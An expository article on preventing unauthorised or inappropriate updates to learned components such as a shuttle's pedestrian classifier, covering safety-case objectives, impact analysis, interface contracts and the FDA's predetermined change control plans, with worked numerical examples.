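# Preventing unauthorised adaptation of learning-enabled systems and keeping their behaviour assured through updates

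## What counts as adaptation, and why it can undo a safety case

A learning-enabled component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Examples include the software that looks for pedestrians in a driverless vehicle and an image classifier that sorts medical scans into benign and malignant. Before putting such a component into service, a manufacturer usually has to convince somebody, often a regulator, that the whole system is safe enough. If engineers later retrain the component, a supplier replaces it, or it keeps learning in use, that safety argument was about an earlier version. Safety engineers therefore need ways to control who may change a learned component and to check its behaviour each time it changes.

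*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) defines a safety case as a valid and comprehensible argument, supported by convincing evidence, that a given system meets its safety goals in a given environment. The paper adds that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since 2020, when the safety standard UL 4600 appeared. A safety case has claims (this vehicle is acceptably safe on these routes), evidence (test records, analyses, inspection reports) and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims.

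An adaptation is any change to a component's learned behaviour after the component first enters use. An update is an adaptation that somebody makes deliberately, by installing a new version.

In a hypothetical fleet of 200 low-speed shuttles, each shuttle carries a camera and a classifier, the learned component that decides whether a person is in the path. All 200 run the same approved version, the baseline, which misclassifies 2.0% of test images. The developers have retrained it, and the new version, the candidate, misclassifies 1.8%. These error rates count both misses, where the classifier reports the path clear when someone is in it, and false alarms, where the shuttle brakes when nobody is there. The operator has to decide whether to install the candidate.

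### How the behaviour comes to change

In online learning, the component adjusts its own parameters using data it receives in service. Parameters are the numbers set during training, such as the weights and biases of a neural network, and they determine how the component responds to any input. If the shuttles learned online, their 200 identical classifiers would gradually become slightly different from one another. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) warned in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that two apparently identical systems may come to behave very differently, which can confuse users and other machines, with potentially unsafe results.

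A frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed in use, changes only when somebody changes it. The most obvious way is for developers to retrain it on more data and release the result. The autonomous systems working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, mentions nightly over-the-air updates that get reduced regression testing (tests that the new version still does what the old one did acceptably) instead of the full engineering process. The vehicle's behaviour changes when new parameters load, which can happen without retraining. For example, a technician might load last year's file or the file for another site. The working group therefore wants developers to manage parameter data as a separate item and to understand its effect on behaviour.

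A system that relies on a large model run by another company can adapt in two more ways. The supplier may replace the model but keep its name and network address, so the system's builder has altered nothing and may not know of the change. Or the weights may stay the same while something around them changes: the standing instructions (the prompt) sent with each request, the memory the system keeps from earlier sessions, or the documents it retrieves before it answers. A frozen model can therefore still adapt in the sense that matters here, and checking that the weights are intact would not reveal it. A shuttle operator who used a language model to turn passengers' requests into routes would face both kinds of change.

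The discussion accompanying the club's 2022 objectives covers neither of these routes. In it, deliberate adaptation typically means loading new parameters. But it starts from the premise that an adaptation changes some aspect of a component's behaviour, and an edited prompt plainly does that. It is hard to see a safety reason for excluding prompt edits.

Some changes undermine a safety case without being adaptations. If the operator moves the shuttles to a town with heavy snow, the classifier responds to any given image as it did before, but the safety case was written for a different environment. *Handling change during operation*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, treats learned change as one example of the operational changes to which a system must respond safely.

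The working group also treats adaptation more narrowly than the plain definition does. It regards its adaptation objectives as much less relevant where every new release goes through the full engineering process, since each release then comes with fresh evidence. The difficulty lies with changes that skip part of that process. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects many of these, and gives four reasons why learned components are likely to need more frequent updates than traditional software. Developers can hardly capture every relevant situation in their data, or address every odd case during verification. Changes in the world bring new requirements. Updates are also technically easy to send, so people may send them for less important reasons.

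### Why the old evidence does not carry over

A safety case covers one specific system. Strictly speaking, a shuttle with new parameters is a different system, and every test result on file is for the old one. Ordinary software has the same problem, which engineers handle by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. When somebody edits the braking module, the engineers know which requirements the edit affects and which tests to rerun, and they can keep the rest of the evidence.

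Retraining removes most of that traceability. Alexander and colleagues explain that the training data encodes the requirements only implicitly, as pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so developers and other stakeholders cannot review them directly. There may be no document stating that the shuttle must recognise a person crouching behind a parcel trolley. If the classifier does recognise one, that is because of the images it was trained on. Retraining can change any of the weights, and each weight affects the output for many different images, so without testing or mathematical proof, nobody can say that any part of the old behaviour is unchanged.

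The Safety Critical Systems Club also points out that when requirements are implicit in this way, many different behaviours may count as appropriate. Two versions of a classifier can both fit the data well and still disagree where the data is sparse.

The shuttle figures show how little an average settles. Per 10,000 test images the baseline makes 200 errors and the candidate 180. Let *f* be the number of images that the baseline got wrong and the candidate gets right, and let *n* be the number of negative flips, images that the baseline got right and the candidate gets wrong. Then

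*f* − *n* = 200 − 180 = 20,

and this difference is all that the two percentages determine. Perhaps the candidate corrected 20 old mistakes and made no new ones. At the other extreme it corrected all 200 and made 180 fresh ones. Both cases produce a headline improvement from 2.0% to 1.8%.

New errors may also bunch together. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 images show a person sitting or lying on the ground in the shuttle's path, and that the errors fall like this:

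| Test images | Baseline errors | Candidate errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a person on the ground | 5 (5.0%) | 25 (25.0%) |
| 9,900 others | 195 (1.97%) | 155 (1.57%) |
| All 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | 180 (1.8%) |

The candidate is five times as likely as the baseline to miss a person on the ground, yet its overall score is better. Images with a person on the ground form a slice (a subset of cases that testers examine separately) that makes up only 1% of the test images, so a 20-percentage-point loss there adds 0.2 points to the overall error rate. A gain of about 0.4 points on the other images outweighs it. All 20 extra errors in the slice are misses, the dangerous kind, while the errors that disappeared elsewhere might mostly have been false alarms.

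The operator cannot tell from the two averages whether retraining has done this. These figures are made up, so they do not show how often it happens in practice.

### The two objectives

The working group addresses the problem with two objectives, each labelled by its place in the guidance. "ARC" stands for the autonomy architecture, the middle of three levels. The level below is the computation, which for the shuttle means the classifier and the hardware it runs on. The level above is the platform, which is the whole shuttle. The architecture level covers how engineers fit the computation into the shuttle, including the checks and monitors they put around it.

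ARC3-1, as the Safety Critical Systems Club worded it in 2022, reads: "Inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur."

An inappropriate adaptation fails to achieve its aims. It might unintentionally lower performance in common or rare situations. It might also harm the parts of the system around it. For example, a candidate that classifies better but takes longer to process each image could deliver its answers too late for the vehicle to brake in time. A parameter file in the wrong format is also an inappropriate adaptation. So is the candidate in the table, even if management approved its release, assuming the loss of performance on people lying in the road was unintended.

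An unauthorised adaptation is one that somebody makes without the proper authority. The working group's examples include changes made by a malicious outsider or a rogue employee, but also by the component's own developers, if they release a version before completing the necessary pre-release steps. For example, if an engineer who is confident in a new classifier sends it to 30 shuttles before the safety review has finished, the change is unauthorised even if the new version is better on every slice. It also damages the safety case, which now describes a classifier that those shuttles no longer run.

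The distinction matters because the defences differ. Testing can show that a classifier performs badly, but not who approved it. A file with a valid digital signature can still contain a poor classifier, because the signature shows where the file came from, not how well the classifier performs. In the first edition, Alexander and colleagues called preventing unauthorised adaptation essentially a cyber security challenge, but by 2022 the working group named two aspects, cyber security and management. The later view seems right, because the Friday engineer holds valid credentials and a system that checks only credentials would let the release through.

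Online learning fits this scheme less neatly. The working group holds that the notion of unauthorised adaptation does not apply to it, because the learning mechanism went through the full engineering process before first release, and the authority granted then covers the changes that follow. This is reasonable for ordinary learning in service, but less so if someone stages misleading scenes in front of a shuttle so that it learns the wrong lesson. The working group would call that an inappropriate adaptation, even though an attacker caused it. Tampering with the learning mechanism itself would presumably still count as unauthorised.

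The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that developers keep out inappropriate updates by setting a minimum level of performance for each of a set of situations, and accepting an adaptation only if it reaches every minimum. It compares this with the criteria that experts use to validate flight simulators, but concedes that aviation is unusually well understood and that a suitable set will be harder to find in many other fields. The set may also have to change as the component or its surroundings change. For the shuttles, a minimum for people on the ground would have ruled out the candidate in the table, if somebody had thought to include that situation and had enough pictures of it for a sound statistical test.

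The guidance acknowledges that rare situations nobody listed are harder to address. Developers often have to weigh a demonstrable gain in common situations against a possible loss in rare ones, and the working group expects them to justify the balance in a structured argument with evidence. A monitor that guards against gross failures can simplify that argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a ready-made outline for arguments about adaptation and change over time.

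Adaptation also affects the people who work with the system. If shuttle attendants were trained on the vehicle's earlier behaviour, the operator has to consider the combined effect of every adaptation since their last training. Ten small updates, each harmless alone, may together change the vehicle so much that the attendants' training no longer matches how it behaves.

ARC3-2 concerns the changeover itself: "Computation behaviour is appropriate before, during and after an adaptation." The working group has four facts in mind. Developers should make an adaptation against a known baseline, and if some shuttles still run an older version because an earlier update failed, developers learn little about those shuttles from a comparison with the approved version. A shuttle may be carrying passengers when the command to update arrives. Loading the update takes time, and the shuttle may have no working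 classifier until it finishes. The loading may also fail. A short gap weakens the safety case only while it lasts, but a failed installation weakens it until somebody fixes the problem. Remedies include a second copy of the classifier that keeps working during loading, or a rule that updates wait until the vehicle is parked and empty.

Neither objective contains a number. The working group wrote for many industries and expects users to define "appropriate" for their own setting and defend the choice. Two shuttle operators could therefore both claim to meet ARC3-1 with very different minimum scores, and a reviewer would have to judge each operator's reasons.

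### Where the objectives come from

The working group's first edition, in January 2019, covered only the computation level. It listed the two objectives as COM1-1 ("should not occur") and COM1-2 ("should be appropriate"). A third, COM1-3, was a suitable degree of commonality across the many copies of a component in a fleet. In its 2020 edition, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) covered the other two levels, moved adaptation to the architecture level, which it considered a better place for it, and rewrote its objectives as outcomes instead of requirements. The 2022 edition has only two objectives under adaptation, ARC3-1 and ARC3-2, and neither is in its list of changes. It deals with fleets of notionally identical vehicles at the platform level.

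The Safety Critical Systems Club published a fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), on 2 February 2024. Its abstract restates the aims and scope of the 2022 edition and does not discuss individual objectives. The SCSC Newsletter (2025) describes it as the culmination of the group's work, which a new Safe AI Working Group is now building on.

The Safety Critical Systems Club has acknowledged that its objectives have had limited testing in practice. Nobody had put them to practical use in 2019, or applied them across an entire autonomous system in 2020. A number of projects had used them by 2022, but the club still did not judge them "proven through use" and said that their justification was much stronger in theory than in practice. In supporting material for the fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), the club explained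 that it had dropped its comparisons with other guidance from later editions because it had established confidence in the content. Those comparisons tested whether the objectives matched what other experts recommend, so they could not show whether fleets that follow the objectives have fewer bad updates.

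## How a safety case argues about change

The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives are outcomes an operator should reach when it changes a learned component, but the operator still has to write the argument that it has reached them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, outlined that argument in their templates for autonomous systems, which the British defence laboratory Dstl sponsored. In their overall safety case, one branch is for showing that a vehicle is safe when it enters service, and the adaptation template supplies the branch for showing that it will stay safe.

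### The Adelard template

The template supports its top claim with three others: that the changes stakeholders have agreed on are adequate, that the developers implement and deploy those changes correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

An agreed change is adequate if its requirements are well defined, complete and valid, and if it suits everyone with a stake in the system. For the shuttles, "make the classifier better" would fail because it isn't well defined, but developers could test "halve the false alarms that shadows cause, and lose no detections of people". Bloomfield and colleagues also want an assessment of how the change affects requirements and hazards elsewhere, because a modified classifier may need extra protection in the monitors around it. They advise developers to work out early which evidence the change will need, so they don't have to piece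 it together afterwards.

The claim about correct implementation covers both learned and conventional parts. The template assumes that ordinary engineering processes are enough for conventional parts, but calls for additional checks on a retrained component. These include regression tests, which for the shuttle candidate would have to cover separate slices as well as the overall error rate. A phased release puts several versions on the road together, so they must also be shown to interact safely. For example, two shuttles running different versions might meet at a narrow gate and each predict that the other will give way. The change process finishes only when the safety case has been updated and approved.

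"Infrastructure" here mostly means policies and procedures. A component failure or an attack needs an immediate response, a security update can follow a slower cycle, and new legislation a slower one still. Periodic reviews should look for reasons to change, for example by comparing incident reports with the hazard frequencies assumed in the original analysis. The procedures will eventually need changing too, and so will the procedures for changing them. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this regress and stop at the frameworks for changing the system and its supporting infrastructure.

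### Reasons to doubt the argument

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim. Some defeaters are reasons to believe that the claim is false. Others, which Adelard calls undercutting, only weaken the support for it. The template lists eleven defeaters for adaptation, each with possible mitigations. These six bear most directly on a retrained component:

| Defeater | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|
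| Developers struggle to trace changes in a learned component to requirements | More testing, including regression tests; a development process that keeps revising the requirements |
| Testers struggle to define simulation cases for the modified component | Use impact analysis to pick cases from the original test specification; test more |
| Nobody can certify or accept the updated system | Write requirements that a non-technical reader can follow; examine the risk of not updating too |
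| No practicable controls exist for changes to the component | Deploy in a limited capacity; use a staged release |
| Changes are too complex to specify | Impact and risk analysis, more testing, limited deployment |
| Changes come too often for the process to capture | Monitor performance continually; define regions within which parameters may change |

Most of these mitigations involve testing more or exposing fewer people. Both are sensible, but neither restores traceability. Testers have no particular reason to try a situation that no requirement mentions, and extra tests may cover more of the same street scenes. In Adelard's own worked diagram, the evidence turns the doubt about conventional changes into a supporting claim, but the doubt about re-verifying the learned component remains as a defeater. An operator that also left unresolved doubts visible would give its reviewer a more accurate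 picture than one that marked every doubt as resolved.

The defeater about frequency has a large effect on the argument because updates can arrive faster than the operator can review them. Suppose a proper review of one shuttle update takes a week. The operator can review about 50 updates a year, but a supplier that sends one every night produces 365. A monitor can help, but only if the operator changes the claim from each version being adequate to the monitor keeping any version within safe limits. The safety case then depends mostly on the monitor. The other option is to define allowed regions of change, which leads to plans that a regulator approves in advance.

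### The risk of leaving the old version in place

Reviewers who consider only whether an update is safe will favour delay. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that not updating may be the greater risk, for instance if someone has found a critical flaw or the operating environment has changed. They ask for both updating and not updating to be investigated.

Some invented numbers show how this might go. The 200 shuttles drive 100 km each per day, 20,000 km in all. Engineers discover a flaw in the baseline that causes one hazardous miss per 400,000 km, or one every 20 days. A full review of the corrected version takes six weeks, during which the fleet can expect 2.1 hazardous misses. Releasing the correction at once would avoid them. But suppose there is a probability *p* that the unreviewed version contains a new fault, ten times as bad as the old one. Over the same six weeks the expected number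 of misses would be 21*p*. The two choices break even at

21*p* = 2.1, so *p* = 0.10.

If the engineers put the chance of such a fault below 10%, immediate release looks better on this measure. But they would normally need the review to find out what *p* is. The operator may also be able to take the shuttles off the affected routes, or slow them down, until the review is over.

### Tracing a change to the evidence it spoils

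Impact analysis means finding which parts of a safety case a change has invalidated. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical format, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. They check the evidence and assumptions first, then follow the links upwards to see which claims have lost their support.

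*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) describes how developers traditionally assess the impact of a change on a safety case manually. They decide whether each item of evidence still supports its claim, check that the argument reflects any new or altered requirements, and review the logic. The paper proposes a method for highlighting some of the impacts automatically.

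Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) built a prototype of this kind for machine learning, described in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*. Their example is a factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. The developers keep a snapshot of the deployed system, its safety case and the documents behind each piece of evidence. They tag every item with terms such as "braking time" or "false positive" and, where possible, restate it as a measurable quantity or a logical formula. When something changes, a database query on the tags finds the items to examine, and the tool shows the invalid ones in red.

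One of their formulas backs the claim that a false alarm is a nuisance and not a danger. Under this formula, if the vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance and the classifier reports an object that is not there, the gap between the two vehicles stays above zero until the front one has stopped. Retraining the classifier does not make the formula false, because the formula already assumes a false alarm. But it guarantees a gap only when the driver behind keeps that distance. If a retrained classifier doubles the number of false alarms, it also doubles the number of times somebody following too closely has to brake hard. A tool that checks only whether the formula is still true would miss this increase.

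Cheng and colleagues sort changes by how much repair the safety case needs afterwards. After the easiest changes, all the evidence stays valid and the developers only need to update the stored parameters. Harder changes invalidate some evidence, but more work, such as collecting more data, can make it valid again. The hardest changes break the structure of the argument. For example, replacing a detector that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel introduces different kinds of error, so people will probably have to rework the case by hand.

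*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, has a similar rule for how much to test. Targeted regression tests may be enough for minor changes, while changes to core behaviour or to people's exposure to hazards may call for a fresh evaluation of the whole system.

Here is how the analysis might come out for the retrained shuttle classifier, assuming that the developers changed only the training data and the resulting weights:

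| Evidence item | Still valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate of 2.0% | No | It describes the old weights |
| 5 misses in 100 images of people on the ground | No | The candidate misses 25 |
| The labelled test images | Yes, if kept out of retraining | The routes and the task are the same |
| Review of the training data | Partly | Nobody has reviewed the images added since |
| Braking distances measured on a track | Yes | Brakes, tyres and vehicle mass are unchanged |
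| Time from image to brake command | Probably | Same network design and computer, but a rerun is cheap |
| Tests of the safety monitor | Partly | Its logic is unchanged, but engineers may have set its thresholds around the old classifier's errors |
| A year of incident-free driving | Partly | It still says something about the vehicle, and little about the new weights |

The test result for people on the ground supports the claim that the classifier detects them. That claim helps to support the claim that the shuttle stops for anyone in its path, which in turn supports the claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on its routes. One failed test has therefore removed support from all three claims, even though the braking measurements are as good as before.

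A query will miss any dependency that nobody drew in the tree and any item that nobody tagged. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may have gaps, and suggest repeating some of the original tests as a check.

### If retraining alters every weight, can a change be local?

The table is based on the assumption that replacing the classifier does not affect the rest of the vehicle. One might object that this is too optimistic, because if any part of the classifier's behaviour may have changed, anything in the vehicle that depends on it may have changed too. On this view, a sound impact analysis would mark the whole safety case invalid every time the classifier is replaced.

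Safety cases usually handle changes to a component through an interface contract, which states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it will deliver in return. The rest of the safety case relies only on the contract, so however much the weights have changed, developers need to recheck only whether the new version still meets it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that proposes contracts covering such things as sensor quality, response time and how a component reports uncertainty, with new versions of the contract as the model changes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) is more concrete and works through a contract with numbers.

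They took a published detector that finds vehicles in laser-scanner data, and considered one hazard: a car has stopped ahead, the detector loses sight of it, and the automated vehicle stops braking. Their simulation and physical analysis showed that an interruption of 0.48 seconds could be enough for a crash at 40 km/h. At ten frames a second, that is five frames. The tracking software downstream remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames before the situation becomes dangerous. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If *p* is the chance of a miss in any one frame, and misses are independent, then

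P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 55.

Salay and colleagues estimated *p* separately for crowded and ordinary scenes and added an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with allowance | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
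| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting each probability by its share of scenes gives about 0.0001 per approach to a stopped car. Assuming such an approach at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart, gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At ten frames a second, that is about one crash in 126 hours of driving at the speed limit. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every run of 14 misses as a crash, but it covers only one hazard. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of it, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because there were only 67 crowded test frames and the allowance for error is therefore large. Collecting more crowded frames would be a better first step than retraining to reduce this upper bound.

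According to Salay and colleagues, when the detector changes, only the per-frame miss rates need to be measured again, on the same test sets, and the higher-level figures can be calculated from them. Suppose retraining raises the 6.7% miss rate to 8.0%. The chance of 14 or more misses in an ordinary scene rises about sevenfold, to 0.00008, and the overall bound rises from 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. A reviewer can see that a small loss in detector performance has a large effect on the vehicle, without revisiting the analysis of brakes or junctions.

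The contract answers part of the objection by letting developers keep evidence that does not depend on the weights. The tracker also provides some architectural containment, meaning that the design around the component absorbs its errors, in this case short runs of misses. But this reply depends on the contract naming everything about the component that matters to the rest of the system, and the contract can fall short of that in at least two ways.

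The formula above assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that fails to recognise one in the first frame will probably go on failing. If, in the extreme case, it misses a given car either in every frame or in none, the chance of a dangerous run equals the miss rate of 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times the 0.00115% given by the formula. Retraining could shift the detector's misses from scattered frames to whole vehicles without changing the per-frame rate, so the new version would satisfy the contract despite being far more dangerous.

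Dependence between components causes the other kind of failure. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which one learned model feeds another. It shows that improving the earlier model can make the later one worse, even after developers retrain the later model to suit the change. The effect also appeared in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. The paper divides the later model's excess error into three parts, which arise because the earlier model's outputs lack something the later task needs, because the later model is too simple to use those outputs well, and because it has too little training data to learn how. Improving the earlier model by its own measure can increase any of the three.

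When two models feed a third, improving one of them can make the system worse, because the two may have been useful together only while they made different mistakes. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one model improves until it is identical to the other, and the system loses the extra information that having both provided. Suppose a shuttle brakes if either its camera or its laser scanner reports a person, and each misses 2% of people, independently. Both miss the same person 0.04% of the time. Retraining cuts the camera's misses to 1.8%, but half of them are now people the scanner also misses. The joint miss rate rises to 0.9%, more than 20 times what it was, even though the camera does better on its own test.

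Engineers can create the same dependence when they tune a later component to make up for an earlier one's faults. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) explains that fixing the earlier component may then not improve the whole system, because the later one still corrects for errors that no longer occur.

The objection is therefore wrong about the braking tests, but right that a contract cannot replace a test of the whole vehicle. The shuttle operator could reasonably keep most of its hardware evidence, rerun every test of the classifier and then test the classifier together with the tracker, scanner and monitor. It should also record the assumptions behind the contract, such as independent misses, and treat the possibility that each is false as a defeater to re-examine after every retraining.

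### Keeping the case current

Safety engineers disagree about how often to revisit the argument and how much of the work to automate. In the oldest of the main approaches, they revisit it when something changes. Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, treat each change as a challenge to the case. Engineers express the challenge in terms of the goal structure, follow the links to find the claims it damages, and decide how to repair them. This suits a component that changes twice a year, but it depends on somebody noticing the change, so engineers would miss a supplier's unannounced model swap.

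*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes using operating data to prompt reviews of the safety case. Engineers identify the most important assumptions, monitor them in service, analyse how the readings affect their confidence in the claims, and respond by changing either the system or the argument. If the shuttle's safety case assumes that people rarely lie in the road, repeated encounters with people doing so would prompt a review before any accident, even if the system had not been updated. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) suggests a similar approach for learned components, continually re-estimating the main parameters in its reliability model. The difficult part is choosing the measurements, known as safety performance indicators, and linking each to the right claim.

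ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018), automates more of the work for software that reconfigures itself while running. Engineers write an assurance argument with gaps where the evidence depends on the current configuration. When conditions change, the software analyses mathematical models of the possible configurations, picks one that meets the requirements, and fills the gaps with the results. The method's developers built prototypes for an unmanned underwater vehicle and a currency-trading service. ENTRUST works because each configuration has a model small enough to check during operation. Nobody has a comparable model of how a retrained image classifier will treat every street scene. The shuttles could perhaps use ENTRUST to choose between two approved classifiers whose miss rates had already been measured, but it could not supply the measurements for a third.

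The University of York has published two methods that cover the original safety case in much more detail. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out 31 activities, from describing the operating environment to verifying the finished system, with argument patterns to fill in. For machine-learning components, the companion method AMLAS covers safety requirements, training data, training, verification and integration into the wider system. Both methods help with impact analysis because they record which requirement each piece of evidence supports.

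SACE offers much less guidance on change after release. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", but its activities stop before deployment, and Hawkins and colleagues place safety management during operation and maintenance outside its scope. The July 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage and kept that limit. An operator can repeat the relevant AMLAS and SACE activities for a retrained classifier, but needs another process to decide when to do so and how much to repeat.

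In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address updates with a "continuous-evolution" pattern. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Three arguments support this claim. First, the developers followed a formal change-control procedure, including the means to roll back. Second, the new version shows no statistically significant loss on safety benchmarks compared with the previous version or an alternative system. Third, indicators collected in service stay within limits the developers declared beforehand. The case also includes timestamped records of re-validation and approval, linked to earlier versions.

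This would be a practical outline for the shuttles, and it fits Adelard's three claims fairly well. Its weak point is the comparison between versions. If the baseline misses 5 of 100 people on the ground and a candidate misses 9, a standard significance test will not find the difference significant, so the candidate passes with nearly twice as many misses. Failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there is none, especially when the slice is small. Like Kelly and McDermid's method, the pattern also works only if somebody notices the update.

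The approaches also differ in how far anyone has tried them out:

| Approach | What prompts a revision | What its developers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adelard template | An agreed change or a periodic review | Worked argument diagrams; expert workshops reviewed parts of the templates |
| Tagged evidence (Cheng and colleagues) | A reported change, matched by database query | A research prototype with a factory-vehicle example |
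| Interface contract (Salay and colleagues) | A new version of the detector | Calculations for one hazard, with a real detector and public driving data |
| Dynamic safety case (Denney, Pai and Habli) | Readings from operation | A proposal, illustrated with an aviation example |
| ENTRUST | Reconfiguration at run time | Working prototypes in two fields, neither with a retrained network |
| Continuous-evolution pattern (Lee and colleagues) | Each update, plus indicators in service | An outline only |

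The last entry needs explaining, because Lee and colleagues do include a real case study. It covers a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders, but it uses a different pattern, for comparing a new process with an existing human one, and does not follow a system through an update. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many affected items their tool finds or misses, which a safety engineer would most want to know before relying on it.

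The wider field has a similar shortage of trials. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and record-keeping for deployed machine learning. Many proposed an architecture or built a prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic production or over a long period. It was not clear-cut which studies belonged in the review, as the two reviewers who read the full papers to decide had an initial agreement score of only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

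## Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

An operator that can review 50 updates a year cannot keep up with a supplier that sends 365. A regulator can ease the problem by approving certain changes before the developer makes them. The developer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and commits to pass marks. If the regulator agrees, the developer may install any version that fits the list and passes the tests. Other significant changes still need fresh approval.

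The regulator is approving a procedure, because the new versions do not exist yet. The developer may release a version without asking again only if three conditions hold together:

authorised = (the change is on the list) and (the team followed the agreed method) and (the version met every criterion).

Suppose the shuttle developers had a plan that allowed retraining, but they tested the new classifier on images they had also used to train it. Releasing it would be unauthorised, however good the classifier was. If they tested it properly and found that it missed too many people on the ground, the plan would block its release because of how it behaved. One plan can therefore cover both parts of the objective that inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur.

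### The American change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed scheme of this kind for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers normally have to make a new submission to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which removes that requirement for changes consistent with a plan the agency has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out non-binding recommendations for what plans should contain when a device uses AI.

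A manufacturer submits its plan as part of the application for the device. The application can take any of three routes: premarket approval, the most demanding; a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate); or a De Novo request, for a new type of device with no predicate. If a plan has faults that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the agency may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Plans are optional, and a company that has one may still submit a change for ordinary review.

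Minor changes that never needed a submission stay outside the plan. The manufacturer documents them in its quality system, the procedures it must follow when designing and making devices. The agency relies heavily on this system because nobody outside the company will check a planned change before release. The agency must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance for such a violation only if the violation is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

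FDA treats failure to follow an authorised plan as a deviation, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law. The agency can then seek seizure of the goods or a court injunction. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a deviation.

Under the American scheme, the plan can generally be changed only through a new submission to the regulator. This requirement stops the kind of regress found in Adelard's template for adaptation arguments, where the procedures for changing a system need further procedures for changing them.

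### What the plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. Three types of change may be suitable. The manufacturer may retrain the model to improve its measured performance, using the same kind of input from the same population. It may extend the inputs, for example to images from another make of scanner. It may also add a claim about a particular group of patients within the population already covered, once it has enough data on them. All changes must keep the device within its intended use. Most changes to its indications (the conditions and patients it is for) do not belong in a plan, because the agency would find them hard to assess beforehand.

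The description also has to state how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every unit will receive the same change. The FDA will consider plans in which the device updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. American rules therefore allow online learning in principle, but the manufacturer has to describe its limits in advance.

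The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the method for each change under four headings:

- **Data management.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how it will keep test data away from the people and programs that train the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
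- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies which processing steps may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set quantity of new data or a measured drift in the inputs. Changes to the network's design need their own justification.
- **Performance evaluation.** The manufacturer fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, and tests the whole device as well as the model.
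- **Update procedures.** These cover installation, labelling, notices to users, training where needed, and monitoring in service.

The protocol must also commit the manufacturer to recording any failure it cannot resolve and leaving the failed modification out of the device. The manufacturer may retest if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each modification alone, explains how one affects another, and considers the effect of making them all. This becomes difficult quickly. If a plan contains *k* independent changes and the manufacturer may make any of them in any combination, the number of possible modified devices is

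2*ᵏ* − 1,

which is 3 for two changes, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Retraining can also happen repeatedly, so even these counts are too low. The agency's advice to include only a limited number of specific modifications makes sense for this reason alone.

### A plan for an invented X-ray reader

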